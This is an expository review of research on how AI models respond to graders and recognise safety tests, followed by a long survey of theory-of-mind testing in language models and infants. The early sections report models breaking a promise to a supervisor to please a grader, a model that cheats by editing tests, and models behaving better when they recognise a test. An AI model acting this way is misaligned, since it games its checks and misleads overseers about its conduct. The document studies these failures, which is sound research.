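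One experiment used two copies of a model, each trained on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain behaviour and company leaders who want the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then did the same tasks. If the behaviour is more common in the copy whose grader supposedly rewards it, the model is following the grader more than the leaders.

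Putting the same information in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might not believe it, or might recognise the test and do what it expects the testers to want. The documents had to describe two opposed preferences because a model that learned only the grader's preference might reasonably assume that everyone shared it. In early trials without opposed preferences, models did assume this, and the method failed.

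Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please either the grader, the users or the company's leaders, using harmless choices of programming style such as single or double quotation marks. The method usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

They then applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more strongly. In a separate test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

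| Snapshot of o3 | Documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents described a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before the extra training, the late snapshot broke its promise about 87% of the time, as one would expect if it took the grader to reward finished tasks. After training on documents that described a grader that rewards honesty but leaders who prefer a finished task, it kept its promise 91% of the time. On an ordinary honesty benchmark, that score would look like good conduct. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

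This is strong evidence that the late snapshot's honesty depended on what it had learned about its grader. It is weaker evidence about models in general, because it comes from one training run of one model family, without the safety training developers normally add. The extra documents might also have changed the models in ways Højmark and colleagues did not measure.

Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a model on programming tasks until it learned to cheat by editing the tests. Results from this model provide some further support. Changing which style the grader supposedly preferred shifted the use of that style by an average of 33 points in the original model and 86 in the cheating version. The documents never mentioned the cheats the model had learned, so it had probably picked up a general tendency to satisfy graders.

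Varied training may encourage reward-seeking. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking is more likely to emerge as the training tasks become more diverse. Working out what the grader rewards helps on every kind of task, while a trick specific to one kind doesn't help on the others.

For many capacities, it doesn't matter why a model performs well. A model that adds correctly only because its grader rewards correct sums can still add. The reason matters much more for honesty, because people want a model to be honest even when no grader is checking.

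### Benchmarks of conduct

Some benchmarks measure conduct, such as honesty or harmlessness. People want to know how a model will use its capacities in ordinary work, but these benchmarks show only what it does in a test. Suppose one model is always honest and another is honest only when it recognises a test. If the second model recognises every item as a test, both get full marks, and the score can't distinguish them.

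Recent models often recognise tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports the model's safety testing, includes a measure of this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines that measure. An investigator reviews each test conversation using tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge model then rates how far the model treated the situation as a test. In 43% of conversations, the rating was high enough to mean that recognising the test had shaped a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier Anthropic models were between 32% and 36%.

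Noticing the test could have changed a choice for better or worse, or changed something unimportant, so these percentages do not mean that Mythos 5.2 behaved well only because it noticed. The main complaint in cheema's article is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect, so readers can't tell how far to discount the good results.

An outside experiment gives a rough idea of how large the effect can be. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Claude models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

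| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 in both conditions, by 23 points without the line and 46 with it. An evaluator whose test both models could easily recognise might therefore greatly overestimate the improvement. The experiment took only a couple of days, these figures come from a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

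*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as their US counterparts.

Safety tests can make models look worse than they are. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models they examined did worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing.

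To see whether such ideas affect behaviour, Hsu and Arnesen varied what they told the models. Saying only that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference, but stating its objective did. Correct and incorrect statements of the objective moved the results a long way in opposite directions. This may help explain the result for Fable 5.2, because the added line disclosed both that the task was a benchmark and what it measured. A poor result on a conduct benchmark is therefore ambiguous, since a model might behave badly because it has misunderstood what the test is for.

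### Green words and harmful decisions

A model's statements may reveal little about its decisions, for example on the environment. Northen and Wang (2026) report in *Beyond the greenwash* that models generally choose the green option in any obvious environmental dilemma. They therefore wrote operational decisions in which one option does irreversible harm for a short-term gain, and presented them at six levels of pressure. The prompt is neutral at the lowest level. Higher levels introduce a performance target, make it the only measure that counts, threaten to decommission the model, or tell it to ignore side effects.

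Qwen3-30B, an openly available model, chose the irreversible harm in about a quarter of cases on average across the six levels of pressure, and in 64% to 77% of cases where the pressure was greatest. Northen and Wang also trained three versions of the model on documents about decisions that benefit people, the natural world and AI systems together. These versions chose the harm in 0.4% to 8.6% of cases on average. The most heavily trained version did worst of the three, so the score did not reliably show how much training a model had received.

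Northen and Wang then added an instruction to open every answer with warm language about sustainability but base the decision on the short-term business figure. The original model's average rate of choosing the harmful option rose from 25% to 97%, yet a benchmark that scored the wording of its answers could have rated it highly. The rate for the most robust trained version rose only from 0.4% to 6.8%, which is good evidence that training had given it a disposition that a prompt could not easily override.

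Such differences are harder to see among the strongest models. Northen and Wang compared 21 models and found that the best already chose the harmful option so rarely that the test could not distinguish a lasting disposition from a surface habit that the pressure had failed to break. As with other conduct benchmarks, a model that recognised the scenarios as a test could resist the pressure there and still give way to it in real use, because the threats and targets exist only in the prompt.

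## Theory of mind tests given to language models

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people, and to predict from these what they will do. Psychologists devised a standard test of it for young children in the 1980s. Language models now do very well on that test, and since 2023 researchers have disagreed about whether this means the models can reason about minds.

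### The false-belief task

In the best-known version, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble. Children begin to get this right at about age four. Younger ones tend to choose the box, where they know the marble is.

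The test works only because Sally's belief is false. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child could answer correctly by saying where it was, without thinking about Sally. Experimenters usually also ask where the marble was at the start and where it is now, to exclude children who have lost track of the story.

The task is less good at ruling out that a child is using a simple rule about behaviour. A child who had noticed that people look for things where they left them would choose the basket without attributing a belief to anyone. François Quesque and Yves Rossetti proposed in 2020 that a valid test must exclude simpler explanations like this one and require the child to separate another person's view from the child's own. Psychologists therefore combine evidence from several kinds of task, including measurements of where infants look.

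Developers train language models on text that includes many retellings of the Sally-Anne story, with the answer. Psychologists who wrote tests for four-year-olds did not have to worry that the children had read about them. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) point out that developmental psychologists designed their tests to control for things a child might pick up from visible behaviour, not to check whether a system can go beyond its training data.

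### The dispute over GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In February 2023, Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of their training. The final version of his study, published in 2024, compared 11 models with children on 40 tasks. Some were like the Sally-Anne story. In others, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model must predict what they think is inside. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the tasks by hand, so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, which *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes as comparable to the performance of six-year-old children.

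Tomer Ullman replied to Kosinski's first draft within weeks. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), he took a story that GPT-3.5 had passed, in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and changed it so that the label should no longer mislead her. The bag is transparent in one version, and Sam cannot read in another. In a third, a friend she trusts has told her that the bag contains popcorn, and in the last she filled it and wrote the label herself. GPT-3.5 still completed each story with Sam believing that the bag is full of chocolate, and gave that answer a probability of between 87% and 98%.

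Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a good average score. This is reasonable if a person with the capacity would almost never make the same mistake, and hardly anyone who understood the story would think Sam had forgotten filling the bag. The failures suggest that GPT-3.5 had learned to match labels with beliefs in stories of this type.

Ullman's results do not tell us much about GPT-4's 75% score. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes a reply in which Kosinski objected that Ullman had picked two of the 40 tasks and written eight true-belief scenarios that an older model failed. Kosinski's published study also scored models much more strictly than the first draft. To pass a task, a model had to get all eight versions of it right, including some in which the character's belief is true. GPT-3.5 passed only 20% of the tasks under that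 rule.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story in small steps to find where models went wrong. They concluded that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model that lacks this piece of common sense might still reason well about Sam's beliefs once it had established what she could see.

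*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, tested models on six tasks. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, reports that the models' behaviour was far from robust and that they had particular trouble with examples written to make them fail.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) is the largest comparison of models with people in this period. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues gave a range of tests to GPT and LLaMA2 models and to 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but had difficulty with faux pas, in which a speaker says something hurtful without realising it. LLaMA2 beat people only on the faux pas test.

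On the faux pas test, LLaMA2's high score overstated its ability and GPT-4's low score understated it. In a faux pas story the speaker never knows about the awkward fact, so a system that habitually attributes ignorance to the speaker will always be right. When Strachan and colleagues varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, LLaMA2's advantage disappeared. GPT-4 could infer what the speaker probably knew, but its responses were so cautious that they often failed to give the answer.

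In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a 2025 letter about Kosinski's study, Pang, Pang and colleagues recommended that researchers test models as they test animals, by excluding simple rules of thumb one by one and building a case from several kinds of evidence. Kosinski's controls had excluded some of these rules, but others, such as learned associations between words, remained possible.

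### Fruit and films

Muchovej and colleagues define a theory of mind as a single set of principles about how beliefs and desires cause actions, which need not be the principles that people use. Someone with such a theory should combine beliefs, desires and costs systematically (coherence) and apply the same principles to any subject matter (abstractness). Their predictions of actions should also fit the mental states they infer when they see those actions (consistency). In November 2024, the researchers tested GPT-4o for all three properties.

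In their first problem, a man named Jason stands next to a closed box. A covered basket is in the far corner of the room, about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason cannot see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes at least one of the fruits. The researchers gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations of beliefs, tastes and actual contents, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "box" and "basket" as the container Jason would open.

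Jason should cross the room to the basket only if he thinks it holds something he likes and the box does not. This is the case in 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and tastes, so always answering "box" would be right about 85% of the time. GPT-4o passed the test of coherence because its answers agreed better with a program that takes account of beliefs, desires and distance than with simplified programs, including one that always chooses the box.

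The second problem has the same logical structure. A visitor to a foreign film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. Each lasts two hours, so he cannot see both. Each is an action film, a romance or a mixture, and he has beliefs about which kind each one is but does not speak the language well enough to check. Waiting replaces walking, and every fruit problem has an exact counterpart about films.

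GPT-4o again agreed best with the full program, but less closely. The researchers measured how well its answers about fruit predicted its answers to the matching questions about films, with a correlation of 1 being a perfect match. They also asked it to infer the beliefs or desires behind an action.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
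| The action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| The beliefs | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| The desires | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

For actions, GPT-4o's answers about fruit accounted for only 23% of the variation in its answers about films, and for desires they accounted for 3%. Changing fruit to films should make no difference, so this is the kind of check Harding and Sharadin recommend, and GPT-4o did badly on it.

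But even a system with a single theory of mind might not have scored 1. When Jason opens the nearby box, his choice usually reveals little about his tastes, so the answer depends mostly on prior expectations about him. One might reasonably expect a man called Jason to prefer action films to romances, but there is no similar reason to expect him to prefer apples to oranges. This could lower the correlation for desires a good deal. Waiting 85 minutes is also a much bigger nuisance than walking 50 steps, so a sensible predictor might be less sure that somebody would do it. Muchovej and colleagues report no human answers to the same questions, so we do not know how far people would fall short of 1.

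The consistency test avoids these difficulties because it compares GPT-4o's answers within each world. Suppose the visitor skips the early film, which he thinks is a romance, for a later one that he thinks is an action film, and GPT-4o infers that he likes only romances. If GPT-4o also predicts that someone with those beliefs and tastes would go to the early film, its two answers contradict each other. The researchers checked whether GPT-4o predicted that the mental states it inferred would lead to the action it was explaining. They also ran a stricter check, which used the rules of probability to calculate from its action predictions what it should have inferred. GPT-4o fell short of near-perfect agreement on both checks in both worlds.

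Muchovej and colleagues go too far in concluding that GPT-4o's predictions of actions are "unrelated" to its inferences about mental states, since two sets of answers can disagree fairly often and still be related. The study is good evidence that GPT-4o did not use a single coherent theory when it answered such questions in a fixed format, but weaker evidence that it had no understanding of minds, because a system might have several narrower theories instead. The researchers expected other models to perform similarly but tested only GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed.

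### Predicting a move and responding to it

People who work out what someone believes normally use that when deciding what to do. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that researchers cannot assume language models do the same. They distinguish *literal* theory of mind (predicting what others will do) from *functional* theory of mind (adapting one's own behaviour to them), and most benchmarks measure only the literal kind.

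Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who always plays the same move. A win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 1, so a perfect player would get 100 points and a random one about 0. The researchers also asked each model to predict the opponent's moves, and calculated what it would have scored by acting on those predictions. Their figures, converted to points, are as follows.

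| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Points if it had acted on its predictions | Actual points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 95 | 3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 95 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 63.7% | 46 | 93 |
| Simple counting program | 97.4% | 96 | 92 |

Llama-2 almost always predicted that the opponent would play rock again, but chose its own moves more or less at random. A later Llama model did worse than the counting program even when the researchers told it what the opponent was about to play. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, played very well but predicted badly. Against an opponent who responded to its own previous moves, it got only about 9 points in 100 rounds.

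This shows that a system can predict well but act poorly, or the reverse. It is less clear that the game has much to do with theory of mind, since the counting program does well on both measures just by keeping a tally. Riemer and colleagues do not see this as a problem, because they define the capacity by its results. By that standard, anything that adapts well to its partners has functional theory of mind. But a test this easy can't distinguish reasoning about a partner from counting moves.

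### Mary and the mouldy crisps

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) looks for a similar gap in everyday stories. In one, Mary picks up a can of crisps with mould inside at a supermarket and walks to the till. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and whether it was reasonable of her to pay. Language models wrote the benchmark's 1,147 stories, and three people checked them. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "thinks", which might prompt a model to consider somebody's beliefs.

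| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Every question has two options, so guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4o's score of 15.3% is far below that, which means it consistently made the same mistake. It blamed people like Mary for ignoring things they had no way of knowing.

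The high scores in the first column are weaker evidence of understanding than they appear, because nobody in these stories is ever aware of the hidden fact, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. The very small Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8% on the awareness questions, while a larger model from the same family scored 62.1%. The smaller model is unlikely to have understood the characters better. The correct answer in the last column is always that the action was reasonable, so a bias towards negative answers would raise scores in the first column and lower them in the last. This bias would not explain the errors in predicting what people will do, because those questions offer a choice between two actions.

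Reminding a model of its own answer often helped. When Gu and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer about awareness into the prompt, the model's scores rose from 67.0% to 96.9% for predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% for judging it. GPT-4o improved too, but still got only 42.2% of the judgements right. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped less. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying it. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour would keep a safe distance, without considering that the neighbour did not know about the snake.

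The effect of the reminder suggests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures were mostly failures of performance. It could draw the right conclusion from Mary's ignorance, but usually didn't take her ignorance into account unless prompted. These failures would still matter to someone relying on the model, since real situations don't include such reminders.

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (October 2026), Saxena, Janzen and Maaß examined how much of this gap researchers can close. On SimpleToM, Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the awareness questions correctly but predicted behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised its accuracy in predicting behaviour to 63.2%, and a little extra training on a related question with its answer raised it further, to 69.7%. Giving the model a related question and answer as an example, without training, raised this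 accuracy to 66.0% but lowered the accuracy of its judgements from 26.2% to 14.0%.

Saxena and colleagues gave three models a correct table of everyone's mental states on another benchmark, where characters' mental states change over time. The best model still got only 42.2% right overall. The models had difficulty reasoning from the mental states, which a reminder could not fix. All three were small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading models.

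Scores also depend on how researchers ask the questions. Gu and colleagues had tested the same Llama model on SimpleToM and got 88.1% for awareness, 38.5% for behaviour and 54.6% for judgement. Their judgement score is more than twice what Saxena and colleagues found.

### Reasoning models and altered stories

Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of steps before they answer. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (January 2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn tested whether such models still fail on alterations like Ullman's. Because Ullman's stories might have been in the training data by then, they wrote new ones, such as one about a shoe box full of toys labelled "nike shoes".

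The reasoning models did well on most of the alterations. On five of the seven, Claude scored 100% with its reasoning switched on and 70% with it off. Those percentages come from only ten questions. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini also got most of them right.

Nearly every model failed the other two alterations completely. In one, Adu puts a flower on top of a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu comes back into the room, and the model has to say where he will look for the flower. The intended answer is the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view. Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models failed because they could not picture the scene. But the story also says that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and some people might give Claude's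 answer too, which the study did not check.

De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, and does not give them a new way of thinking about minds. They base this partly on earlier research into mathematics and programming. Their view fits the effect of reminders on SimpleToM, but they could not test it directly, because Claude with reasoning switched off is not the same as Claude before it was trained to reason.

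They also reproduce another group's results on a reworded set of Sally-Anne stories. The character's belief is false in some stories and true in others, and the true-belief stories are the control. "Effort" is a setting for how long a model reasons.

| Model | False-belief stories | True-belief stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
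| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

o1-preview got a perfect score on the false-belief stories, but its poor results on the true-belief stories suggest that it often treated characters as mistaken whether or not they were. With more reasoning effort, o3-mini got much better at the false-belief stories and much worse at the true-belief ones, so its average stayed at 64%. The full version of o1, however, improved on the true-belief stories as its reasoning effort increased, though it still got fewer than half right.

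### Passing without spelling out the beliefs

In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a very small model could pass benchmarks about nested beliefs. "Where does Anne think the marble is?" is a first-order question, and "Where does Anne think Sally thinks it is?" is second-order. They trained a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 3,200 questions, none above the third order, and gave it only the answers to learn from. It then got 88% of fourth-order questions right, up from 24% before training. GPT-4o, which had no such training, got 46%.

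Models trained in this way became almost unable to do grade-school mathematics, so the training had not made the small model more capable in general. In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers and let them write out their reasoning. One small model's accuracy on a benchmark of nested beliefs rose from 41% to 79%, while its answers became 88% shorter. The larger models kept writing out who believed what. Their reasoning was useful, because another model's score on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 77% when it received that reasoning with the conclusion removed.

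Computer programs generate many of these stories from templates, so there may be easy rules for answering them. In one example, five people go in and out of a playroom and move a tangerine, and the question is where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks it is. The correct answer is wherever the tangerine was when those four people were last in the room together. This rule needs only a record of who was where. It would fail if someone phoned Chloe to say the tangerine had moved.

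Lu and colleagues' result is weaker evidence than the similar one for chest X-rays, where a small model outscored radiologists without receiving any images and so cannot have been reading X-rays. The small Qwen model received the whole story, and it might have kept track of people's beliefs as adults usually do, without writing them down. The experiment shows that a model can pass without explicit reasoning about beliefs, but leaves open whether it can pass without representing them.

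In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (November 2026), Sahin, Webb and Frankland identified a group of components inside a larger Qwen model that respond when a representation no longer matches the world. The components responded to Sally's out-of-date belief, but also to an out-of-date photograph, which involves nobody's point of view. Much of the model's success on false-belief stories therefore seems to come from a general ability to track mismatches. Sahin and colleagues do not rule out that the model also has some machinery specifically for beliefs. A general mechanism is also not, by itself, evidence that the model lacks theory of mind, since people may well use one too.

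### Following a conversation

Stories about marbles and tangerines are short and follow a pattern. FANToM, a benchmark from 2023, uses conversations in which people come and go, so some miss things that others hear. It has several types of question about each gap in knowledge. One might be what Linda believes, and another might require a list of everyone who knows a certain fact. Under the strictest scoring rule, a model must answer every question about the same gap correctly, which makes it harder to pass by exploiting the form of a particular question.

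In 2023, the best model scored 12.3% by this rule, and people scored 87.5%. In a 2026 rerun on a fifth of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. Unlike the original test, the rerun used a language model as the grader, so the comparison is approximate, but the improvement is far too large for the change of grader to explain. Developers have since released stronger models, so the gap between models and people may be smaller now.

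The models did better when they could choose between two descriptions of someone's belief than when they had to list everyone who knew a piece of information. People did about equally well on both. Some of the models' mistakes were clear failures to track who had heard what. In one conversation, Claude Opus 4.8 treated a man as if he had heard a story told before he arrived. Other mistakes came from excessive caution, much like GPT-4's on the faux pas test. GPT-5.5 left people off its lists unless they had explicitly shown that they knew the information.

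At least one of the apparent mistakes may be an error in the benchmark. In one conversation, Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in later and says that she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina does not know about the tradition, because she was absent when he described it. The model answered that Collin believes she does know, because he has mistaken her for Elena. The grader marked this answer wrong, although it attributes a false belief to Collin that the answer key does not account for.

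## Spontaneous behaviour as evidence in infants and animals

Some researchers prefer to watch what infants and animals do when nobody asks them anything, because a question can prompt the thinking it is meant to test. Asking a child where Sally will look for her marble makes the child think about Sally, and a child who would not otherwise have done so may then work out the answer. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got much better at predicting what Mary would do with her mouldy crisps once researchers reminded it that she did not know about the mould.

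Behaviour is *prompted* if it follows a question, instruction or cue that points to the capacity under test. It is *spontaneous* if it shows the capacity without any such prompt. The same act can be either. Suppose a boy tells his sister that the biscuit tin is empty. He does this spontaneously if he has just seen her reach for the tin, but not if his mother has just asked him what his sister thinks is in it.

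This distinction is easy to confuse with the one between tasks with a fixed list of answers and open-ended tasks, in which the person or system chooses what to do. All four combinations are possible.

| | Fixed answers | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | An experimenter asks a child whether Sally will look in the basket or the box | A teacher asks a child to make up a story about someone who is mistaken |
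| Spontaneous | An infant watches someone reach into one of two boxes, and the experimenter times how long the infant looks | A toddler at play sees her father looking for his keys in the wrong room and brings them to him |

An open-ended task makes lucky guesses and stored answers less useful, but the child still learns from the teacher's request that the story should involve a mistake. The infant gets no such hint. However, with only two reaches to compare, chance or a preference for one box could easily produce the expected result.

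### The argument for spontaneity

Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun (2024), in *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI researchers rely too heavily on prompted tests. The case for spontaneous behaviour can be put in four steps:

1. A question about what someone believes can supply the idea of considering their beliefs.
2. A right answer may therefore depend partly on the question.
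3. Behaviour that nobody asked for cannot depend on a question.
4. Spontaneous behaviour is therefore better evidence of the capacity.

Gurney and colleagues support the first step with research on memory. People recall more words from a list if they get a related word as a cue, and imagining an event can lead them to believe that part of it happened. Children can likewise tell from the question about Sally which behaviour matters and what sort of answer is acceptable. A model could learn the usual response to such questions without representing anyone's beliefs. Gurney and colleagues do not go as far as the fourth step. They say both kinds of test are valuable, and that a machine with robust social intelligence would both respond to prompts and reason about people without being asked.

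Spontaneous reasoning has been defined as a set of unintentional mental processes. An observer cannot see whether a process was intentional, but can usually find out whether anyone asked a question, so the definition used here depends only on whether a question was asked.

A child who thinks about Sally only because of the question, but then works out the answer from what Sally saw, still understands false beliefs. The question helps produce a misleading pass only if it gives away the answer or prompts a response the child has learned to give to similar questions.

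The fourth step depends on how often a child without the capacity would behave the same way. Suppose that 95% of children who understand false beliefs answer the question about Sally correctly, and that 50% of the others guess correctly. Suppose also that 30% of the first group would bring their father his keys, and 5% of the second. A child who understands false beliefs is then about twice as likely to answer correctly as one who doesn't, and six times as likely to bring the keys.

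A wrong answer is stronger evidence than a failure to bring the keys. A child who does not understand false beliefs is ten times as likely as one who does to answer wrongly, but only about 1.4 times as likely to leave the keys where they are, because most children in both groups would leave them. On these figures, spontaneous behaviour is good evidence of understanding when it occurs, but its absence is only weak evidence against it. However, the 5% chance that a child without this understanding brings the keys has to cover every other reason a toddler might have for carrying them to her father. If that chance were 25%, bringing the keys would be weaker evidence of understanding than answering the question correctly.

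### A toy watermelon and two boxes

Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, tested 56 infants who were too young to answer questions. Each infant watched a woman play with a toy slice of watermelon and hide it in a green box opposite a yellow one. She then reached into the green box on two more occasions, as though to get the toy. Next, something moved while the woman either watched through an opening in the back wall or could not see. Finally, she reached into one of the boxes and stopped, and the researchers timed how long the infant looked. They assumed that infants look longer at actions they do not expect.

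There were four versions of the middle part, and each infant saw one.

| What the woman saw | Where the toy was | Where she should have thought it was | Reach that infants watched for longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The yellow box moving and returning, without the toy | Green box | Green box | Into the yellow box |
| The toy moving to the yellow box | Yellow box | Yellow box | Into the green box |
| Nothing, while the toy moved to the yellow box | Yellow box | Green box | Into the yellow box |
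| The toy moving to the yellow box, but not its return | Green box | Yellow box | Into the green box |

In all four versions, infants looked longer when the woman reached into the box where she should not have expected the toy. All four differences were statistically significant, although only seven infants saw each combination of version and reach.

Much of this study's strength comes from comparing the four versions. If infants had expected the woman to reach for the toy's real location, the results in the last two rows would have been reversed. If they had expected her to keep reaching into the green box, the results in the second and fourth rows would have been reversed.

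As with the Sally-Anne story, the simple behavioural rule that people look for a thing where they last saw it also fits all four rows. Onishi and Baillargeon give two reasons for rejecting this explanation. The first is their assumption that children are born with a system for interpreting behaviour in terms of mental states, but that is close to the point in dispute. The second, better reason is that in further experiments, which they had so far presented only at conferences, infants could predict where someone would search even when that person had not seen the toy disappear and had to infer where it was.

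### Attempts to repeat the infant studies

According to the 2020 study *Actions do not speak louder than words*, decades of research have shown that the results of spoken false-belief tests are highly robust. Results from tests of spontaneous behaviour have been much less robust.

Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) used looking times to test whether 18-month-olds expect people to act on false beliefs. The infants seemed to have no clear prediction about what a mistaken person would do. In another experiment, the team did replicate an earlier finding that two-year-olds respond to someone else's ignorance.

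Other researchers record where children look just before a person acts. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, twice failed to replicate a well-known study of this type, first with 48 children aged two to three and then with 78 children aged 25 months. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tried again with 160 toddlers and the original materials, and their team included two researchers from the original study. They found no evidence that the toddlers anticipated the action at all, so the toddlers' looks could not show what beliefs they attributed to anyone.

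Some results have been positive. *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) reports that toddlers judged characters by their intentions even when a false belief about a toy's location had spoiled a well-meant action. But *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) describes a 2018 survey of 65 published and unpublished studies in which partial and complete failures outnumbered successes.

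ManyBabies, an international group of infant researchers, ran a much larger study with supporters and critics of the early findings among its researchers. They made a cartoon in which a bear chases a mouse through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each of the two lower exits. The mouse hides in one box, and the bear goes into the tunnel after it. While the bear is out of sight, the researchers record which exit the viewer looks at. After four rounds, the mouse moves from one box to the other before the bear sets off. Some viewers see the bear watch the mouse move, while others see the bear leave at the back and miss it. The toddlers' caregivers closed their eyes or wore opaque sunglasses.

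The researchers began with the contrast between knowledge and ignorance because they expected it to be easier than false belief. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* reports results from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. The percentages below come from the statistical estimates in the full paper, which Zimmer's thesis reprints. They show how much of the time spent looking at the two exits went to the one on the mouse's side.

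| Viewers | Bear knew where the mouse was | Bear did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

The adults behaved as the researchers had predicted, and even tended to expect the ignorant bear to choose the wrong exit. The toddlers did the opposite of what was predicted, looking more at the mouse's exit when the bear could not have known that the mouse was there.

The researchers suggest several explanations for this. Toddlers rarely looked back at the bear while the mouse was moving, so they may have lost track of what the bear had seen. They may also have become bored when the bear watched the mouse hide, because it had done so in every earlier round. Or they may have realised that the bear was lost and expected the mouse to give it a signal. The first and last explanations predict the same looks, although the last implies that the toddlers understood more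 about minds than the test was meant to detect, and the first that they understood less.

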